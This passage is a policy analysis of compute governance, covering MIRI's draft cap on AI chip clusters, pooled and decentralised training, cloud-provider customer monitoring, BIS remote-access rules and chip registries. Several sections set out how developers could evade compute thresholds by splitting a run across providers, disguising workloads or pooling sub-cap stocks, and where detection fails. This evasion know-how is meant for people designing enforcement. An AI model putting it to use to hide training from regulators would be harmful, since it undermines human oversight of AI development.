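The draft calls anything above the cap a "covered chip cluster". The term applies to "any set of AI chips or networked cluster" that is too large, and chips form a networked cluster if they meet any one of three tests:

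- **Location:** the chips are in the same place.
- **Bandwidth:** the connections between separate machines add up to more than 25 Gbit/s.
- **Joint work:** the chips "are networked to perform workloads together".

The location test counts chips in the same place together, whether or not they are connected. In one of the draft's examples, three servers in the same building with eight H100s each count as 24 chips. This makes inspection easier, because the owner cannot evade the cap by disconnecting servers before a visit. But the draft does not specify a distance, so it is unclear whether two buildings on one campus count as the same place.

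The drafters chose 25 Gbit/s because it is slower than the links between AI machines in a data centre but faster than almost any connection to a home or ordinary office. According to MIRI's *Catching illicit distributed training operations during an AI pause* (2026), they assumed that developers considered consumer connections impractically slow for training. Covenant-72B has since cast doubt on that assumption. It had an average of 17 participants, each with at most 500 Mbit/s of download capacity, so their combined capacity was at most 8.5 Gbit/s, about a third of the limit.

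The remaining test, joint work, applies at any distance and any connection speed. An INTELLECT-1 participant with eight H100s had only half the capped amount, and the run used ordinary internet connections, but fourteen such participants training one model would have formed a covered cluster of 112 H100s. The original draft therefore already prohibited unmonitored distributed training. MIRI accepts this and says the difficulty was enforcement. If inspectors found one small set of chips, the owner could deny that it was part of a larger cluster.

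The draft also doesn't define "any set of AI chips", the opening words of the definition. The phrase could cover all the chips that one company owns, wherever they are, in which case the three tests add very little. Or it could cover chips in different cities only when their connections or their work join them. The second reading is more plausible, because another part of the draft lets people keep small stocks unmonitored, but a court or an inspector would want an explicit definition.

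### Article V: small stocks and large facilities

Article V permits stocks below the cap to stay where they are, provided that nobody aggregates or networks them into a covered cluster, rotates them among sites to defeat monitoring, or uses them for prohibited training. A separate paragraph forbids breaking up an existing cluster so that the pieces fall below the cap.

Each condition addresses a different weakness of a limit on size. Without the ban on breaking up clusters, the owner of 100 chips could respond to the agreement by dividing them into seven sets. The rotation clause is needed because an inspection records only the hardware present that day, and the Decoupled DiLoCo experiments showed that a run can change hardware partway through. The aggregation clause repeats much of the joint-work test but makes it an explicit condition of exemption.

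Governments would have 120 days to find every covered cluster, list its chips and connections in a register, and bring the chips into facilities declared to the technical body. They would update the register at least every 90 days. Chips too broken to use would still count until someone certified their destruction. These duties fall on governments, so each country would need its own laws to bind companies and individuals.

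The agreement would therefore gather chips physically while forbidding people to pool them where inspectors can't see. Inspectors can watch a few large sites much more easily than thousands of small ones, and a government could switch a large site off if it had to. Big data centres would mostly stay where they are and remain privately owned. Smaller clusters might have to move into larger facilities, and their owners would use them remotely, as cloud customers already do. A company could presumably link two declared data centres, provided inspectors could still verify what the chips were doing.

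Consolidation has a serious drawback, though, because a government that decided to break the agreement would already have the hardware assembled and ready to use. The drafters considered destroying the chips instead, which would force such a government to spend years rebuilding, but they preferred to keep the benefits of existing AI services and rely on monitoring. Their choice is more persuasive to people who mainly fear cheating by individuals or companies than to those who mainly fear cheating by governments.

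Article VIII covers research as well as hardware. It restricts work on distributed or decentralised training methods that would let people develop superintelligence outside monitored facilities. Depending on how the technical body classified it, a paper on a better version of DiLoCo could need official review or be illegal to publish.

### How long 16 chips would take

The cap and the training thresholds are meant to fit together. Sixteen H100s at their top 16-bit speed perform

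16 × 989 trillion = 1.58 × 10¹⁶ FLOP per second,

so they need

10²² ÷ (1.58 × 10¹⁶) = 632,000 seconds, or 7.3 days,

to reach the monitoring threshold. Every further factor of ten in the threshold takes ten times as long. The middle column below assumes 40 per cent utilisation. The last column shows ten such sets working together at the same utilisation, with no losses from pooling.

| Total FLOP | 16 H100s at peak speed | 16 H100s at 40% | Ten sets of 16 at 40% |
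|---|---|---|---|
| 10²² (monitoring) | 7 days | 18 days | 2 days |
| 10²³ (ban on further training) | 10 weeks | 6 months | 18 days |
| 10²⁴ (general ban) | 2 years | 5 years | 6 months |
| 10²⁵ (EU AI Act) | 20 years | 50 years | 5 years |
| 10²⁶ (California SB 53) | 200 years | 500 years | 50 years |

A developer could match the peak-speed column by training at 8-bit precision with 50 per cent utilisation, settings the drafters call optimistic but realistic. An H100 performs about twice as many operations per second at 8-bit precision as at 16-bit, and the draft counts each of those as a full operation.

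Whether two years is long enough to put someone off depends on how fast AI is moving. A developer who starts a very long run can lose to one who waits, buys better chips, uses better methods and finishes sooner. Rahman uses a formula from Epoch AI for the longest run worth starting:

longest run = 1 ÷ (g_hardware + g_software + g_investment)

Each g is the natural logarithm of a yearly growth factor. Computing power per dollar now grows 1.37-fold a year, the efficiency of training methods threefold and spending on leading models 3.5-fold. The logarithms are 0.31, 1.10 and 1.25, which add up to about 2.67, so the longest sensible run is 1 ÷ 2.67 years, or four and a half months. In that time, 16 H100s would perform far less than 10²⁴ FLOP.

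Under an agreement like MIRI's, the growth rates would fall. Rahman assumes 6 per cent a year for hardware, 50 per cent for software and 3 per cent for investment, which raises the limit to about two years, almost exactly as long as 16 H100s would need at the peak-speed rate. So the cap has little margin against a patient developer with good software, and the margin shrinks the more the agreement slows progress, because developers then have less reason to hurry.

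Better training methods reduce the margin further. If the number of operations needed to reach a given capability falls by two-thirds each year, a cap offering the same protection would have to fall from 16 H100-equivalents to about 5 after one year and below 2 after two. If methods become only 50 per cent more efficient each year, the cap would still have to fall to about 7 after two years. This is largely why the research restrictions are included. Without them, a country would have to keep lowering the cap until it covered ordinary computers.

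The cap does not have to be 16. A cap of 64 would spare many more laboratories, and a single cluster would still need about 15 months to perform 10²⁴ FLOP at 40 per cent utilisation. The drafters considered a cap of 8, but smaller clusters are harder to find.

All of these times assume that a cluster works alone. If pooling lost no efficiency, ten pooled sets would need six months instead of five years to reach the general ban's threshold, and a hundred would need less than three weeks. Real pools do lose efficiency, but a cap on size protects very little unless it also covers sets that work together.

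### Rahman's model and the memory limit

Rahman built a simulator to estimate what would happen if people got around the aggregation clause. The results suggest that they could exceed every existing training threshold by pooling sets of hardware that each stay below the cap. The estimated cost rises steeply, reaching billions of dollars for 10²⁶ FLOP.

Rahman acknowledges that this is an extrapolation. He based the main efficiency factors on experiments with at most 16 billion parameters and 16 copies of the model, then extended them to models 10 to 300 times as large and up to 250 times as many copies. He thinks the general finding is robust but the exact values are quite uncertain, particularly above 10²⁶ FLOP. He also assumes that the developer has enough fresh text to train on and will risk discovery for up to two years. However, Covenant-72B compressed its updates much more than he had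 assumed possible, and he revised the simulator to match.

A pooled run can also pass a threshold without producing a good model. Because memory at each site is limited, a pool tends to train a model that is too small for the amount of computing used, on far more data than the model can use well. In Rahman's largest case, a pooled run equivalent to 10²⁶ FLOP in one data centre produces a model only as good as one from a well-planned run of about 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP, which is roughly the estimated training compute of GPT-4, released in 2023. This figure is hard to reconcile with his conclusion that pooled training below the cap could match current leading models, even allowing for better training methods since then.

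The original cap counted only speed, so chips with a lot of memory for their speed could hold a much larger model while staying under it. Rahman proposes adding a memory limit of 1,280 gigabytes, the total for 16 H100s with 80 gigabytes each. A cluster would be covered if it exceeded either limit.

Rahman estimates that this would cut the largest model that fits at one unregistered site from 240 billion parameters to about 91 billion. The lower figure is plausible, because ordinary training needs 12 bytes per parameter, so 1,280 gigabytes would hold 107 billion parameters before allowing for anything else in memory. A developer could still divide a larger model among several sites, but training would be less efficient. For the same quality of model, he expects the developer to need about five times as many sites, and the cost to be about 50 per cent higher for a model trained with 10²⁵ FLOP.

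MIRI had given a higher estimate when it announced the change, saying that this nearly doubled the cost of secretly training leading models. The two estimates may refer to different sizes of run, but it is safer to rely on the later one, which is more detailed. Either way, a 50 per cent increase would probably not deter someone prepared to spend tens of millions of dollars on an illegal model. The larger number of sites matters more, because each one needs equipment and staff and gives inspectors or informants another chance to discover the operation. Rahman makes the same point and does not claim that the limit would make evasion impossible.

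The November 2025 definition counted only computing speed. On 9 April 2026, MIRI announced that it had added the memory limit. Its plain-language summary of 12 May still gave the cap as 16 H100-equivalents without mentioning memory, and Rahman's paper of 28 May still presented the limit as a recommendation to the drafters. The revised draft includes the limit in its definition of a covered cluster, but Article V still explains the term, in brackets, as a set of chips with capacity greater than 16 H100-equivalents, which the draft defines as a unit of speed. Someone with slow chips and a lot of memory could therefore argue that Article V doesn't apply to them.

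The definition also needs to make clear which type of memory counts. Rahman proposed counting high-bandwidth memory, the expensive kind found in AI chips, and argued that film studios' rendering farms would be unaffected because their graphics cards use a cheaper kind. But the revised definition refers to "accelerator memory", which could include both. If it does, a studio with 54 graphics cards of 24 gigabytes each would be over the limit. Rahman also writes that only clusters with 4,000 gigabytes or more would have to register, which cannot be right if the limit is 1,280.

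### Does pooling defeat thresholds altogether?

Ball went further and argued that the same technology was making compute thresholds a poor basis for any lasting regulation. He was writing after California's governor vetoed SB 1047, an earlier bill, in 2024.

Part of Ball's argument applies whether or not computing is pooled. As computing gets cheaper, a fixed threshold covers more small companies, and lawmakers come under pressure to raise it. But developers also learn to build equally capable models with less computing, and a higher threshold would miss those models. Ball notes that 18 months after GPT-4's release, models with 8 billion parameters matched the original on key benchmarks. He adds that reasoning models such as OpenAI's o1 improve when they spend more computing on each answer, which a limit on training does not count.

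Decentralised training makes this worse, in his view, because a developer can divide 10²⁶ operations in many ways. If a law requires data centres to check only customers who rent enough computing to train a large model, people will know they can avoid the check by renting less than that amount from each of several data centres.

This is a good argument against limits that apply to one facility at a time, including the cluster threshold in Biden's order. It is weaker against the EU and California thresholds, which apply to the whole run. Under those thresholds, dividing the run only gives a developer a better chance of hiding it, and Ball does not worry much about the leading companies doing that. Pooling therefore changes very little for a law aimed at large firms that publish their models and deal with regulators every week.

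In 2024 he was unsure whether training could span data centres with different owners or different types of chip, and he thought a version resembling Folding@home was unlikely. Later training runs have mostly strengthened his argument. Covenant-72B combined hardware from unrelated participants, Decoupled DiLoCo combined two generations of chip without losing quality, and Pluralis-8B used mostly consumer GPUs. None of these runs came close to 10²⁶ FLOP, so his argument is stronger against a low threshold like MIRI's than against the one Ball had in mind.

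A cluster cap with a joint-work test counts the parts of a cluster together however someone divides them, so splitting the cluster does not legally avoid the cap. In practice, an inspector still has to find out that the parts are connected. Ball would probably see that as proof of his wider point, that governments which try to control AI in this way will drive development out of sight, as happened with drugs. He would prefer them to build institutions that can cope with AI once it exists. He and MIRI's drafters disagree more about the danger than about clusters. The drafters start from the belief that superintelligence could kill everyone, so they do not see coping afterwards as an option.

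### Can the joint-work test apply to ordinary computing?

The joint-work test has to be broad to cover pools that communicate slowly over long distances. But the draft doesn't define "workloads", and the word is not limited to AI. Computers on a network routinely work together to render films, forecast the weather and run online games.

The definition requires AI chips, a category that includes GPUs and may include other hardware that people can effectively repurpose for AI. The drafters accept that no clear line separates AI chips from other hardware and rely on total capacity instead. MIRI puts an H100 at 3 to 10 times the capacity of most consumer PC hardware, so 16 of them correspond to 48 to 160 personal computers. Hardly any household has that many, but a university computer room or a large gaming café might, and the location test could apply there regardless of what the machines were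 doing.

Folding@home, which networked volunteers' GPUs to simulate proteins, shows the difficulty best. At its peak, it had about 150 times the capped capacity. Read literally, the joint-work test makes it a covered cluster. Its chips would then have to be in declared facilities, which is impossible for a project that runs on home computers. The draft allows lighter verification for clusters that are unlikely to be used for AI, but those clusters must still be in declared facilities. The draft's explicit exceptions for safe activities, such as medical technology, apply to training runs.

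The test could cover only networks that train or run AI models. That would exclude Folding@home and rendering farms, but an inspector would then need to know what a network is computing, not just that it exists. It would still include Petals, whose volunteers run finished models together, even though the draft otherwise allows people to keep using existing models. Limiting the test to training would exclude Petals too, but it would leave large pools free to run a dangerous model if one ever leaked.

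The joint-work test could also depend on intent. Article V already does this in places, since it forbids rotating chips "to defeat monitoring" and breaking up clusters to evade the rules. A similar condition in the joint-work test would protect people who pool hardware for ordinary reasons. But it would also help the person the drafters were worried about, who has one small set of chips and denies any connection to the others, because enforcers would have to prove a motive as well as the connection, which is already hard to prove.

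The duty could instead fall on whoever coordinates the work. Someone who lends one graphics card to a network cannot tell whether the total exceeds 16 H100-equivalents, but the organisation that assigns the work usually can. Prime Intellect, Pluralis and the operators of Covenant-72B's validator could each have counted the hardware in their own runs and registered it. This rule would work for every large pooled run documented so far, but not for a true peer-to-peer network, which has no coordinator.

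## Monitoring customers and workloads at cloud providers

The coordinator of a pooled training run may choose not to register it, so regulators need other ways to detect it. Many developers rent their hardware from cloud providers, which already know who is paying and how many chips each customer uses. *Governing Through the Cloud* (Heim, Fist and colleagues, 2024) proposed that regulators use these providers as intermediaries, as they already use banks to combat money laundering.

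One provider usually serves several AI companies, so a regulator could deal with a few providers instead of every developer. The proposal targets customers who use enough computing to build or run the most advanced models. It also covers large companies' use of their own data centres, because otherwise a company like Meta could avoid the rules by not counting itself as a customer. Companies are less reliable when reporting on themselves than on unrelated customers, though, and several of the leading developers own their data centres or have close ties to a company that does.

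### What providers would do

A provider would verify who its large customers are and whether their computing jobs match what they have declared. If a customer claimed to be training several small models, for instance, the provider could check that claim against how the customer was using the machines. Heim and colleagues suggest spot checks for less risky work and continuous monitoring for riskier work.

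The provider would also keep records of who used how much computing and when, much of which it already tracks for billing. In many cases it would give these records to the government only in response to a warrant or a suspected violation, but it might have to report very large training runs without being asked.

Providers can also enforce rules directly, because they control the machines. A provider could refuse to start a run above a legal threshold until the customer proved it had notified the government. It could slow or stop a suspicious job during an investigation, or close the customer's account. The proposal's remaining task for providers is security, mainly protecting AI models from theft, which matters less for pooling.

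Heim and colleagues call this a conceptual model, not a finished policy. They also warn that other countries would have to join, because AI companies could otherwise move their work to places with looser rules.

### What a provider can see

*Detecting Compute Structuring in AI Governance is Likely Feasible* (Seferis and Fist, 2026) builds on the 2024 proposal and has the best list of what providers can observe.

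| Information | Does the provider have it? | What it shows |
|---|---|---|
| Name, billing address, payment card, internet addresses | Yes | Who is paying |
| Number and type of chips, hours of use | Yes | The most computing the job could have used |
| Electricity use | Yes | Roughly how hard the machines are working |
| Network traffic between machines and in and out of the site | Yes | Whether machines work together, and whether they exchange data with other sites |
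| How busy each chip and its memory are | Some providers | The actual amount of computing, and clues about the type of job |
| Code, training data and training settings | Not without access to the customer's files | What the customer is really making |

Chip-hours alone give a useful estimate of how much computation a customer uses. If a customer rents 1,000 H100s for 30 days, the job cannot exceed about 2.6 × 10²⁴ FLOP at 16-bit precision, and at 40 per cent utilisation it would use about 10²⁴. Heim and colleagues think providers can do this kind of accounting with existing tools, and could probably distinguish large-scale training and inference from other work.

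They are less optimistic about measures that depend on the content of a job. A provider can't tell which data a model is learning from, or whether the developer ran a required safety test, unless it looks at the customer's code or data. For example, it could not have told whether a model was subject to the lower threshold for biological data in Biden's executive order. It also can't cut off one dangerous model while leaving the customer's other work running, because it doesn't know which model is which.

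"Confidential computing" might eventually help, by using special hardware to prove a specific fact about a job without revealing the rest of it. Seferis and Fist cite an estimate that chipmakers would need two to four years to build this into AI hardware.

### One job at three providers

Suppose a law requires every provider to report any job above 10²⁵ FLOP. A company wants to train a model with almost three times that much. It rents 3,000 H100s for 90 days from each of three providers and connects them with low-communication software. At 40 per cent utilisation, and ignoring any losses from pooling, the records look like this:

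| | Chips | Chip-hours | FLOP | Above the limit? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Provider A | 3,000 | 6.5 million | 9.2 × 10²⁴ | No |
| Provider B | 3,000 | 6.5 million | 9.2 × 10²⁴ | No |
| Provider C | 3,000 | 6.5 million | 9.2 × 10²⁴ | No |
| All three together | 9,000 | 19.4 million | 2.8 × 10²⁵ | Yes |

All three providers have followed the law, and none has anything to report. Halving the limit would require the providers to report this company, but it could then split the work among six providers. The company could also avoid the need for special software by training the model at A for 90 days, moving the partly trained model to B and finishing at C. This would take three times as long, but each provider's records would show the same total.

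Only someone who sees all three sets of records can add them up. The providers could share records with each other or send them to a central body. In both cases, the records would have to identify the customer consistently and include the dates and chip-hours. They would also need to show traffic between the sites, because a company that trains three unrelated models at three providers could use as many chip-hours as one that splits a single model across them. Heim and colleagues therefore call standardised reporting across providers crucial.

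### Can regulators detect a split job?

In a paper at the AI conference AAAI, Seferis and Fist argue that cloud providers can probably detect a large training run that a customer has tried to disguise. They consider three disguises, which are splitting the run into jobs done one after another, splitting it into jobs done at the same time, and making it look like something else, such as a weather simulation.

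Their method first sorts individual jobs by three measurements: the total number of operations, the operations per second and the speed of the links between machines. A job counts as training if it exceeds the limits for all three or if the customer declares it to be training. It counts as potential training if it exceeds only one or two of the limits. To enforce a legal threshold of 10²⁶ operations, they suggest a limit of 10²⁴ for a single job, since several smaller jobs may belong to one training run.

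The method then adds up the computation in each customer's suspicious jobs if they ran in sequence, or if they ran at the same time and exchanged more than a set amount of data. If the total or the average speed is too high, an inspector takes a closer look.

The speed limit is there to make evasion slow, since nobody can make it impossible. Seferis and Fist assume that a developer wants to finish training within about 18 months. They would set the limit so that anyone who stayed below it needed at least three years, by which time the model would be out of date. For a run of 10²⁶ FLOP, that works out as

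10²⁶ ÷ 95 million seconds = 1.06 × 10¹⁸ FLOP per second,

or about 1,070 H100s at top speed.

A developer can disguise a training run by adding fake activity, but Seferis and Fist point out that this never reduces the computing the run needs, so a run that would exceed the limits still exceeds them when disguised. This approach would produce many false alarms, because a popular chatbot also uses many fast, closely linked chips. Seferis and Fist accept this because, they argue, only a few companies operate at such a scale. But 1,000 H100s running for a month at 40 per cent utilisation are enough to trigger a closer look, so inspectors would spend much of their time on ordinary services.

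Seferis and Fist call the method feasible in the sense that it works in theory if its assumptions are true. They argued that it would catch each type of evasion but did not test it on real workloads, so nobody knows how often it would miss a real training run or wrongly flag another workload. They note that Google and others have published data about jobs in their data centres, but that these jobs don't resemble the training of a leading model.

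Those assumptions are demanding. There must be fewer than ten providers able to support a leading training run, and all of them must verify their customers and report large jobs to one another or to a central body. Seferis and Fist say that this reporting only partly exists, and that the main obstacle is political, since the United States, the European Union and China would have to cooperate. The method also examines one customer at a time. If three companies with the same secret owner each rented from a different provider, it would add their jobs together only if identity checks had uncovered the owner.

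Kryś and colleagues are more doubtful. They agree that a regulator might detect a split run from how much data a cluster sends and which internet addresses it communicates with, but they expect this to be difficult unless providers share information. In 2025, they judged that work on customer checks and monitoring was progressing too slowly.

Seferis and Fist argue that even a thousandfold reduction in communication between sites would leave a large amount of traffic at regular intervals. This should look suspicious, because a normal training run has little reason to exchange data with the outside world. Kryś and colleagues reply that INTELLECT-1's sites synchronised only every 38 minutes, and that developers could change the timing enough to hide the pattern.

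Later results support Kryś and colleagues on this point. Each participant in Covenant-72B sent an update of about 2 gigabytes every 21 minutes, an average of 13 Mbit/s. That would hardly stand out in a commercial data centre, although repeated contact between the same rented clusters still might. Training a leading model would be easier to notice because bigger models have bigger updates. Seferis and Fist discuss experiments on models of at most about a billion parameters, and acknowledge that their method would fail if sites could train with almost no communication.

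The method also depends on a high legal threshold. Training Covenant-72B took less than half of the computing that Seferis and Fist would allow in a single job. If the threshold were 10²⁴ operations instead, as in MIRI's proposed ban, the same three-year calculation would set the speed limit at the speed of about 11 H100s, and many customers use that much hardware.

### Do only a few companies matter?

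In March 2025, Lennart Heim and Konstantin Pilz argued in Transformer's *Decentralized training isn't a policy nightmare* that only about a dozen companies owned enough hardware to train a leading model, even if they spread the training over many sites. A government could track those companies' chip purchases and ask the cloud companies among them about their biggest customers. A secret network of data centres would require a great deal of money, scarce chips and fibre-optic cables, and its construction would be hard to hide.

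This still looks right for the largest models, since the decentralised training runs documented so far are much smaller and three companies hold most of the cloud market. But market share is only a rough guide, because it doesn't measure ownership of AI chips.

The point about cables is now less convincing, since Covenant-72B was trained over ordinary internet connections. Transformer also warned that reinforcement learning needs less communication and could make training harder to monitor. INTELLECT-2 soon demonstrated this, though only by improving an existing model.

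The argument fails for low thresholds. At MIRI's limits, the relevant companies include any that can spend $500,000 on chips, and a dozen phone calls would not be enough to find them all.

### Customer checks in US law

Biden's executive order called for some of the duties that Heim and colleagues describe. To implement them, the US Commerce Department proposed a rule in January 2024 that would have required US cloud companies to verify the identity of foreign customers and report those who trained highly capable models. Heim and colleagues wanted to extend these checks to American customers, since an American company could also train a dangerous model. Trump later revoked the order, and the status of the proposed rule as of late 2026 is unclear.

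Since then, lawmakers have focused on China. The United States bans the sale of its most advanced AI chips to Chinese companies, but for years those companies could apparently rent the same chips in other countries. National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026) describes how Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia and Thailand became major importers of AI chips as data centres there began to serve Chinese customers.

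The House of Representatives passed the Remote Access Security Act by 369 votes to 22 on 12 January 2026. According to CM Trade Law's *House Passes Remote Access Security Act to Limit Adversaries' Remote Access* (2026), the bill would allow the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the Commerce Department's export control agency, to require licences for remote use of controlled chips and to punish violations. The bill leaves the details of any customer checks to later rules. *Remote Access Security Act (RASA)*, a brief from the AI policy think tank IAPS, argues that the Senate version defines cloud services too narrowly.

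The Senate had still not passed the Remote Access Security Act in mid-November, according to NDTV Profit's *Nvidia's New 50% China Rule*. In early December, congressional leaders agreed to attach three other chip bills to the annual defence package: the AI Overwatch Act, the Chip Security Act and the Match Act (Eastland, *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia, chip sales*). If the Remote Access Security Act does not pass before the outgoing Congress ends, its supporters will have to reintroduce it.

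Without waiting for Congress, BIS issued an interim rule, *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), which has been in force since 19 November. The rule requires a licence to supply advanced chips to an overseas data centre if the supplier knows that the data centre will provide a "significant volume" of computing to companies with headquarters, or a parent company, in Macau or in a group of countries that includes China, Russia and Iran. Data centres that already served such customers have 90 days to obtain a licence. The rule exempts the recommendation systems of online shops and social media.

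BIS defines a significant volume as more than 12 million units of "total processing performance". This measure multiplies a chip's speed, in trillions of operations per second, by the number of bits in each number it works with. For an H100, that gives

989 × 16 = 15,824, and 12,000,000 ÷ 15,824 = 758 chips.

The limit is about 47 times MIRI's cap and less than a hundredth of the cluster threshold in Biden's order. A cluster of H100s at the limit, running at 40 per cent utilisation, would need just over a year to reach 10²⁵ FLOP.

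Unlike Biden's order, the new rule covers hardware at more than one site. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) explains that the limit applies to a single data centre or to "linked data centers", which share resources, balance workloads and replicate data as a unified whole. A cloud company could not avoid the limit by splitting one customer's chips between two of its linked sites.

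The clause is less useful when the customer does the linking. If a Chinese company rented 500 H100s from each of three unrelated providers, each provider would be under the limit. The customer's own software might turn the three sites into "linked data centers", but the providers would probably not know. The duty to get a licence depends on knowledge, which, as Jones Day's *United States Imposes License Requirements On Remote Access To Significant Computing Power* (2026) points out, includes awareness that something is highly probable. But one provider's records would rarely show that a customer was highly likely to be linking its site to others.

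The rule does require serious customer checks. National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026) says that BIS expects chip suppliers to keep records of how a foreign data centre checks its customers, including who directly or indirectly owns them. If the data centre can't or won't provide the information, the supplier must resolve the problem before going ahead. A regulator would need ownership checks like these to connect jobs rented under different company names. However, the rule concerns where customers come from, not what they train, so an American developer can still split a run among three clouds without triggering it.

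The rule may also face a challenge in court. WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) notes that BIS previously advised that renting out computing power was not subject to export controls, and supported the Remote Access Security Act, apparently because it thought it needed the extra authority. BIS now calls the rule a "logical extension" of existing controls. It will accept comments until 19 January 2027 and could still change the limit or the definition of linked data centres.

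Another bill, the Cloud Security Act, deals with information sharing more directly. Two members of the House introduced it in June, and it would let cloud companies voluntarily report suspected misuse by foreign adversaries to the Commerce Department (IANS, *US Cloud Bill Targets China AI Loophole*, 2026). That could help when a provider notices something odd, but none of the three providers in the example would have had reason for suspicion. Finding a job split across providers would require routine reports on large customers, and neither this bill nor the November rule would create a shared record of that kind.

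### Marketplaces and networks without an operator

Compute marketplaces do not fit these rules neatly. Heim and colleagues had in mind companies that own and operate data centres, but a marketplace may own no chips, and the people who list their machines on it may own only one or two. A law would have to state who counts as the provider.

Putting the main duty on hardware owners would make little sense. Someone who rents out a single graphics card would have to check customers' identities and keep records that show only a tiny part of any large job. Exempting small owners would spare them this work, but it would also exempt most of the hardware unless someone else counted it.

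The marketplace operator is a better choice, because it can verify a customer once and add up everything the customer rents. If a customer rented 100 machines from 100 different owners, the operator would still see one customer with 100 machines. In this respect a marketplace is easier to monitor than three separate clouds, although a customer could still use several marketplaces.

The operator would know less about the machines, however. It has no electricity meters or network equipment in the owners' homes and offices, so it would have to rely on software that the owners could alter. It could close a customer's account but could not stop an owner from dealing with that customer privately. Many marketplaces would also undermine the assumption that a regulator needs reports from fewer than ten providers.

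BIS's November rule already covers some of this. It applies to indirect access, according to National Law Review, so a foreign company can't avoid the limit just by renting through an intermediary. But the limit refers to one data centre or several linked ones, and it is unclear whether it covers machines in hundreds of unrelated places. If a marketplace kept no customer records, its larger hosts might still find it harder to buy advanced chips, because suppliers have to treat missing information as a warning sign.

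Token-based training networks may have no customer to identify. Nobody rented the pool that trained Covenant-72B, so a regulator would have had to require those running its validator to identify the people who supplied the hardware.

A true peer-to-peer network would have nobody to carry out these duties. Even contributed work would be checked by the participants' own machines, using cryptographic proofs, as Kryś and colleagues explain. Ordinary cloud companies could still identify participants who rented hardware from them. But participants who owned their machines would have no provider to report them, so a regulator would have to find their chips.

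## Finding and tracking chips outside the cloud

Cloud monitoring misses any company that runs its own chips on its own premises, because nobody else checks its identity or independently records its chip-hours. Heim and colleagues wanted large companies to report on their own data centres, but this only works for owners the authorities already know about. To reach other owners, a regulator has to find their chips on site or track the chips from the factory.

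### What power use and satellite images reveal

*How to Catch a GPU* (2026), by Koopmanschap and Barten of the nonprofit Existential Risk Observatory, examines how well methods of finding and controlling AI chips work as sites get smaller. It considers only whether each method is technically feasible, leaving aside law, cost and national sovereignty.

A site with 10,000 H100-equivalents draws about 10 megawatts, nearly all of which turns into heat. Removing it takes rows of cooling towers or large water-cooled chillers, which are unusual for a building of only 2,000 square metres. In the United States, 43 per cent of commercial buildings above 18,500 square metres have a cooling tower, compared with 3 per cent of smaller ones. Analysts can therefore identify such a site in satellite images without the host country's permission.

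Smaller sites use the same cooling equipment as many other buildings. In electricity records, steady power use day and night distinguishes a data centre from most commercial buildings, but not from cold stores, paper mills or cryptocurrency mines. The counts below come from a 2023 estimate by Pilz and Heim, and Koopmanschap and Barten calculated the range in the middle row from the other two rows.

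| Site size (H100-equivalents) | Power | Typical cooling | Data centres worldwide above this size |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 10 MW | Cooling towers or large water-cooled chillers | 335 to 1,325 |
| 1,000 | 1 MW | Air-cooled chillers, as on hospitals and hotels | About 1,325 to 30,000 |
| 100 | 0.1 MW | Ordinary air-conditioning units | 10,000 to 30,000 |

A site in the bottom row fits in a 12-metre container. Its power use doesn't stand out either, since the United States alone has millions of mid-sized commercial electricity customers.

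The evidence for 10 megawatts as the limit of reliable detection is thin. It comes from one open-source program for classifying satellite images, which found every data centre above 10 megawatts in its sample and missed all four smaller ones. Koopmanschap and Barten accept that intelligence agencies may do better. But their estimate assumes that nobody is trying to hide the site. They think a deliberately hidden site of even 10,000 to 100,000 H100-equivalents could go unnoticed, although hiding one at the top of that range would be difficult.

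All of this concerns sites far above the size that matters for a strict cap. At the same ratio of power to chips, a set of 16 H100s draws about 16 kilowatts, roughly as much as two home chargers for electric cars. The chips from one site at the 10-megawatt limit would make up 625 such sets. Even the 758-chip limit in BIS's November rule is well below the size that satellite images reliably reveal.

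### A chip's path through a registry

A chip registry records who holds each AI chip, where it is and to whom it is transferred. Rahman traces the idea to a 2023 proposal by Fist and Grunewald, who wanted to support export controls by having owners report the possession, transfer and decommissioning of chips.

The record would begin at the factory, where the number of companies to watch is smallest. TSMC makes most of the advanced processors and dominates the packaging step that joins them to their memory. Only SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron make the high-bandwidth memory. An inspector could compare these companies' figures, because each finished chip needs a processor, memory and packaging.

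Counting chips at the factory is not enough if the factory is wrong about who is buying them. According to Tom's Hardware's *US lawmaker wants gov't to enforce regulation*, the chairman of the House Select Committee on China says that Huawei obtained millions of processors from TSMC in 2023 and 2024 through a front company, Sophgo. Lawfare says this was discovered only when an independent research firm, TechInsights, examined a Huawei chip and concluded that TSMC appeared to have made it. By then, millions had already shipped. The US government responded with a rule that requires chip factories to presume an advanced chip is a controlled AI processor unless an exemption applies. Tom's Hardware reports that the Trump administration said in May 2025 it would not enforce the rule, though the chairman says factories have generally followed it.

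At the sale, the seller would record the buyer and check who really owns the buying company. The buyer would then report the address where it installed the chip, and an inspector could visit to confirm. If the owner transferred the chip, both parties would report it, so that if one failed to, the records wouldn't match. When the chip was retired, someone would have to certify that it had been destroyed, since an owner could otherwise declare a working chip broken and keep using it.

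The registrar could then calculate

missing chips = made − in registered use − in transit − certified destroyed.

The result gives the number of missing chips but not their location. A few missing chips might only mean careless paperwork, while thousands missing from one distributor would justify an investigation.

Rahman considers a registry especially useful against pooling, because a pool needs more chips than a single data centre to get the same result. Whoever builds the pool has to obtain those extra chips without the registrar noticing. But this works only if the registry covers small holdings. MIRI's draft agreement lets people keep stocks of chips below the cap without monitoring, and someone could combine those stocks into a pool. A register that listed only covered clusters would omit them.

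Even a complete registry would not show which chips work together. It could provide leads, for instance if the same investor had paid for small sets of chips in thirty cities, but an investigator would still need evidence that those chips were working together.

### Checking a location by signal delay

Owners can lie about where their chips are, and inspectors cannot visit every chip often. Brass and Aarne proposed in 2024 that chips confirm their own approximate location. A server in a known place would send the chip a random number, the chip would sign it with a secret key stored in its hardware, and the server would time the reply. No signal can travel faster than light, so the reply time sets an upper limit on the chip's distance from the server.

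Light in optical fibre covers about 200 kilometres per millisecond. The signal has to go there and back, so

maximum distance = (round-trip time ÷ 2) × 200 km per ms.

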